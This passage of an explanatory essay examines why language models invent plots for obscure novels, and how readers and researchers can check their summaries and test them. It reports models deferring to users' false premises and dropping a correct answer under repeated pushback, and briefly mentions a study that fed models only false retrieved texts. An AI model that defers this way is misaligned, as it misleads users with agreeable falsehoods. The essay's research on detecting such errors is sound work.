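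When a model accepts a false premise, it may have learned the truth and deferred to the user anyway, or it may have learned nothing that contradicts the user. There is also a more charitable explanation. People usually ask about scenes that exist, so the question is itself some evidence that the scene is real. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the question = odds before × k

where k is how many times more likely people are to ask about a scene if it exists than if it doesn't. If agreement rates roughly follow these odds, a k of about 7 would explain why the five models accepted a Hitler reference in 47% of films when only 11.6% have one. But the same k predicts agreement of about 24% for dinosaurs and 8% for time machines, far below the actual 46% and 36%. Reasonable trust in the user can explain only part of the agreement.

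The most direct way to distinguish deference from missing knowledge is to ask a neutral question and a leading one in separate conversations. For the botanist novel, these could be "Does the vicar write a confession?" and "Why does the vicar write his confession?"

| Neutral question | Leading question | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "No" | Accepts the confession | Deference to the user |
| "I don't know" | Accepts the confession | Missing knowledge, which the question fills |
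| "Yes" | Accepts the confession | An error the model would make anyway |
| "No" | Rejects the confession | Knowledge of the plot, or a habit of rejecting premises |

A question with a true premise, such as that the botanist finds pollen, would help settle the last case. If the model denies that too, its denials don't show any knowledge of the book.

By this test, deference explains much of the difference between models on famous films. In HAUNT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok were 91% to 92% accurate when they checked all five models' statements, but Grok accepted far fewer of its own false events. Other research also finds that a model's answers change when its knowledge can't have changed. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, models objected less to a false statement if the user attributed it to a textbook instead of a friend. In an example from *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior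 via Representational Effective Theory* (2026), a model corrected the myth that swimming after a meal causes dangerous cramps, held to the correction through three challenges, and then gave in. *SPINE* (2026), which tests models under this kind of sustained pressure, also records whether the correct fact remains anywhere in the reply, which would show that a model had given in without losing the information.

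For obscure fiction, the case in the second row of the table is probably the most common. A model that has never learned how the botanist novel ends has no reason to reject the vicar's confession, even if it rarely defers to users. A neutral question would not mention the confession, but the model would still have to guess the ending or decline to give one.

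## Checking a summary and testing a model

A reader who has a chatbot's summary of the botanist novel but not the book can check the summary by asking again, asking another model, having the model search the web, or looking for a copy of the book. Only the last method compares the summary with the text, so the other three can miss a false plot. Most of the evidence on how well those three work comes from trivia, science questions and short biographies.

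### Asking the same question again

If a novel has one detective and five new conversations produce five different ones, at least four of the answers are wrong. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues tested on older models in 2024, turns this kind of disagreement into a number. Their program groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "the vicar did it" and "the murderer is the vicar" count as one. The program then calculates

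SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of group c. For chatbots that don't reveal their probabilities, the share of answers in the group is a good substitute.

| Five answers to "Who solves the murder?" | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Five different detectives | 1.61 |
| One detective three times, two others once each | 0.95 |
| The same detective five times | 0 |

With ten answers per question, the method averaged an AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. A version that compared only the wording scored 0.69.

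Whole summaries are harder to compare, because one may cover the murder and another the detective's childhood. Farquhar and colleagues faced this problem with GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little else written about them online. They split the biographies into 150 claims, turned each claim into questions it would answer, and collected three new answers to each question. Comparing the answers detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. A reader can do the same by hand. If the summary says that Inspector Pym exposes the doctor, the reader can ask "Who solves the murder?" without mentioning Pym.

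Asking in a new conversation is best, because once an invention is in the text, the inventions that follow it look less uncertain. Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy was about 30% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run, although the later ones were nearly four times as common.

Disagreement can also be a false alarm. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the program treated a full date and the year alone as different answers, though both were right. With the botanist novel, it might count "Threlkeld" and "the old botanist" as two people.

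Agreement is harder to interpret. Suppose a model that has learned the detective's occupation gives it 95% of the time. The probability that all five answers agree on it is then 0.95⁵, or 77%. If a model that hasn't learned it gives "policeman" 20% of the time, the probability of five "policeman" answers is only 0.03%. But if its default is so strong that it gives "policeman" 80% of the time, that probability is 33%. Agreement then multiplies the odds that the model has learned the answer by only about 2.4.

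Strong defaults seem to be common. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) warns that models trained to follow instructions may vary their answers very little even when they are uncertain, which makes the entropy misleadingly low. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked at errors that models repeated in all 15 extra answers to a question. On trivia and science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied but only 0.36 to 0.54 for errors that didn't. The low scores are almost inevitable, because the repeated errors were chosen for their lack of variation. More worryingly, larger models made far fewer of the errors that vary, but about as many of the repeated ones or slightly more. Repeating the question may therefore expose a smaller share of the mistakes as models improve.

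Asking the model to judge its own answer didn't solve the problem either. This method scored between 0.53 and 0.75 on the repeated errors. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh and Shokri, 2026) concludes more generally that such detectors measure consistency rather than correctness.

A control question can help a reader tell whether an answer is only the model's default. A reader who has been told five times that a book's detective is a policeman could ask the same question about a similar-sounding made-up title. If the answer is again a policeman, the five matching answers are weak evidence about the real book. If the model declines to answer, the control is uninformative, because the model may have detected that the title is fake.

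### A second model

A second model's agreement may not be independent confirmation, even though its weights are different. In *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), 13 models, all now outdated, wrote multiple-choice questions about things that don't exist and marked one of the four options as correct. Other models then answered without seeing anything else the first model had written. Guessing would match the marked option 25% of the time.

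When the questions were about invented concepts in subjects such as physics and law, the models matched the first model's answer 54% of the time. The rate was 86% when the first model had written a paragraph about the concept before writing the question, although the answering model never saw the paragraph. Three AI researchers who tried a sample of the questions did much worse than the models.

The researchers repeated the test with invented short stories, which is closer to the problem of obscure fiction. In one question, models had to choose what message was hidden in an antique locket that Sarah found in the basement. The options were map coordinates, an old photograph, an apology and a secret code, which was the marked answer. Models matched the marked answer 54% of the time when the story was only imagined and 58% when the first model had written it. They answered 84% of these questions,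 even though none had a true answer.

The multiple-choice format probably makes models look more alike than they would in a plot summary, where they have no list of answers to choose from. In the questions based on a paragraph, for example, the marked option was often the longest, though always picking the longest could not explain the full result. Models agree less when they invent freely. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) found that about one in five of the concepts models invented shared a property with another model's concept for the same item. Models from the same company were 2.3 times as likely to share two properties as models from different companies, so a second opinion should at least come from a different company's model.

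*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 71 models made the same mistakes on 14,042 four-option exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this, since two good models would give the same right answer and both be marked wrong.

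Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Of the questions on which one Qwen model repeated a wrong answer, a larger Llama model repeated the same answer on only 9.6%. But the 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, while the 9.6% also covers those that the second model got right. The 60% is more likely to apply to a reader with an obscure novel, because if hardly anyone has written about the book, the second model probably hasn't learned the plot either.

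A second model is much more useful when it can reach the right answer in a way the first couldn't. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement between models was the best way to pick the right solution to reasoning problems on every test that wasn't too easy. But a model can't work out the name of a fictional postmistress the way it can work out a mathematical answer. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) draws on a pool of 15 models so that the others can outvote one that repeats a mistake. This works only if most of the others don't default to the same mistake.

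Agreement between models is also good evidence that a title exists. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked academic references that models had produced. When only one model gave a title, about one in six was real, judging from the improvement the paper reports. The share was 87.4% when two models gave the same title and 95.6% when at least three did. There are so many possible titles that two models will rarely invent the same one. A plot offers fewer choices, so two models that both name the doctor as the culprit may have made the same obvious guess. If they agree on an unusual detail, such as the botanist finding pollen on a coat, they probably learned it from text about the novel.

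### What a web search can settle

Retrieval directly addresses the cause of a false plot. In Hicke and colleagues' test, models given the whole novel wrote far fewer sentences that matched no chapter. But a web search usually finds much less than that, and it can go wrong in several ways.

If the search finds no page about the book, the model must either decline to answer or fall back on what it learned in training. Kalai and colleagues note that their analysis of why models guess also applies to models with search.

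A search may find the wrong work, such as a better-known novel with the same title or a film of the book. Adding the author's name and the year helps rule out unrelated works with the same title, but it helps less with adaptations, because pages about a film often name the novelist too.

A model that searches the web may find only reviews that conceal the ending of a murder mystery. It can then cite a real review for the premise and invent the murderer. A reader can catch this error in a minute by looking for the murderer's name on the cited page, but may not bother after seeing a genuine link.

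Finally, the page itself may be wrong, sometimes because a model wrote it. Brzozowski and Chung found that names models tend to give invented characters appear on a clinic's staff page, in fake customer testimonials and in stories on Amazon and Medium. If a website publishes a chatbot's false summary of an obscure novel, another chatbot may find and cite that page. It could be the only page about the novel, whereas hundreds of pages would contradict a false summary of a famous one.

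Asking several models doesn't help if they all read the same page. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) tested models from three companies on questions for which every retrieved text was false. The models agreed 96% of the time and were wrong 99% of the time. This was a deliberate attack, so it shows the worst case, not how often a normal search goes wrong.

Searching again may not help much either. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), one model wrote posts promoting things that didn't exist, and the researchers measured how often models later recommended those things.

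| Model | After reading earlier posts | After searching again |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.3% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.5% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.0% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.8% | 72.6% |

The choice of model mattered far more than the extra search. The experiment simulated a social network and did not involve novels, but the same weakness would matter if the only web page about a book were false.

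If no reliable page gives the ending, the reader needs the book. With a searchable e-book or a library scan, the reader can test a summary quickly by checking the names of minor characters and the last few events before the premise.

### Books that do not exist

In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* published a summer reading list in which ten of the 15 titles were invented. NPR's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* reports that the list credited Isabel Allende with *Tidewater Dreams*, supposedly her first climate fiction novel, and Percival Everett with *The Rainmakers*, about a future American West where artificial rain is a luxury. The list also included real books, such as Ray Bradbury's *Dandelion Wine*.

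The list was part of a supplement from the syndicator King Features, and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* also ran it. The freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, admitted that he had used AI and not checked the results. *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* (Bauder, 2025) reports that King Features fired him. The false plots suited their supposed authors. The list gave Andy Weir, who writes science-heavy thrillers, a plot about a programmer who discovers a conscious AI. It gave Min Jin Lee, whose best-known novel follows a Korean family, a plot about Seoul's underground economy.

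The librarian Eddie Kristan told 404 Media, in *Librarians Are Being Asked To Find AI-Hallucinated Books*, that library users had been requesting nonexistent books since late 2022. He said the problem got worse that summer, when several users asked for the same false titles from the list. He now routinely checks WorldCat, a shared catalogue of library collections, according to a summary of the report on Slashdot.

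The problem extends beyond novels. In *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, Vergano reports that the Library of Virginia estimates ChatGPT generates 15% of the reference questions it receives by email. The figure is rough, since it isn't clear how the library identifies these questions. Some of them cite published works or archive documents that don't exist. In WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026), Emilia Marcyk of Michigan State University says she can't definitively prove that a reference doesn't exist and can only say where she would expect to find it and that it isn't there.

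Invented titles and false summaries of real books need different checks. A catalogue search usually exposes an invented title, but it doesn't expose a false plot for a real book, and finding the book may even make the summary seem more trustworthy. An invented title can also lead to real books by accident, which a false plot for a real novel doesn't do. In *The teacher lies sometimes* (2025), Sloan describes asking Claude for books on a fairly obscure subject. None of the six it recommended existed, but three of the authors did, and one had spent a career on the subject, so Sloan soon had real books to buy.

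Catalogues are also weaker evidence than they used to be. A listing shows that a book is for sale, but not that anybody has checked its description. Willamette Week's *How AI-Generated Books Ended Up on Powells.com and Other Indie Sites* (2026) describes a customer who bought a sewing guide credited to "Stem School" from the website of Powell's, a large independent bookshop. The shop's staff believed that AI had produced it. A search for the same author name returned 334 results, all published in 2025 or 2026. The books had reached the site automatically through a distributor. Libraries have the same problem. American Libraries' *Books by Bots* (2025) describes a librarian who ordered a children's book on rabbits after seeing only its cover.

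### A test for obscure fiction

Researchers could test models directly by asking them for the plots of works at every level of obscurity and comparing the answers with the works themselves. They could choose 100 novels in each of five bands, from fewer than ten reader ratings to more than 100,000. They should also count the texts that retell each plot.

The test needs two kinds of control. Unpublished novels, borrowed from their authors, would show how much of a plot a model can guess. If 40% of the claims about little-known published mysteries are right, and 15% of those about unpublished mysteries, the share that comes from knowledge is roughly

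(a − g) / (1 − g) = (0.40 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15) ≈ 29%

where a is the share of right claims for the published novels and g is the share for the unpublished ones. This assumes that the claims are equally specific in both groups. "Old secrets come to light" is true of nearly every mystery, so vague claims need a category of their own. If a model declines to describe the unpublished novels, the researchers would have to tell it to guess, and use the same instruction for some of the published ones.

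Asking a model about invented titles would show how often it describes books that don't exist. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses invented names rather than obscure real ones because nobody can establish whether a real name was in the training data. The researchers generated names of places, drugs and diseases from the letter patterns of real ones, then removed any that turned up in databases or web searches. They still call the remaining names unfamiliar rather than proven absent from the training data. The same caution applies to an unpublished novel, because its author may have posted a chapter online.

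Each model would summarise each work from the title and author alone, with web search, and with the full text, several times each and always in a new conversation. Comparing the three would show which errors come from missing knowledge and which remain when the model has the full text. The unpublished texts should go only to systems that won't train on them, and only after the other two tests.

Checkers would then split the summaries into single claims, compare each claim with the book, and mark it as right, wrong or too vague to judge. They would sort the wrong claims into types such as altered causes, role swaps and invented characters. Using a model as the only checker is risky. In Kim, Garg and colleagues' experiment, judging models overrated models weaker than themselves, because a judge will mark a mistake as correct if it makes the same mistake itself. Giving the judge the novel should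 reduce this problem, but people would still need to check a sample.

A table of test results should list abstentions in a separate column. Zhou and colleagues reported the share of questions that models answered and the share of those answers that were correct as separate figures. Tests on plots should also have a category for partial abstention, in which a model gives the premise but says it doesn't know the ending.

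With 100 novels in a band, if half the summaries contain a serious error, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. Splitting those summaries into 2,000 claims wouldn't make the result as precise as 2,000 separate tests, because errors tend to cluster within a summary.

Researchers have already done most of the parts separately.

| Part of the test | Closest existing work | What is missing |
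|---|---|---|
| Works in bands of popularity | Sun and colleagues, on films and books | Plots, since they asked only for catalogue facts |
| Title-only summaries compared with the text | Hicke and colleagues, 150 novels | Obscure novels, since all 150 had Wikipedia plot summaries |
| Single claims checked by people who had read the book | *FABLES*, 3,158 claims | Summaries written without the text |
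| Single claims about little-known subjects | Farquhar and colleagues, 150 claims | Fiction, since the subjects were real people |
| Invented names as controls | Jung and Gonen, over 60,000 names | Real obscure books for comparison |
| "I don't know" counted separately | Dutta and colleagues, on films and novels | Obscure works, and summaries in place of true-or-false statements |

No published study seems to have used unpublished novels as a control or combined all these parts. The main obstacle is finding people who have read the books. *FABLES* relied on readers who had chosen the novels for pleasure, and a novel with six ratings has few such readers. But the novel's author could check a summary in minutes, as Craig Brown did for his own book.
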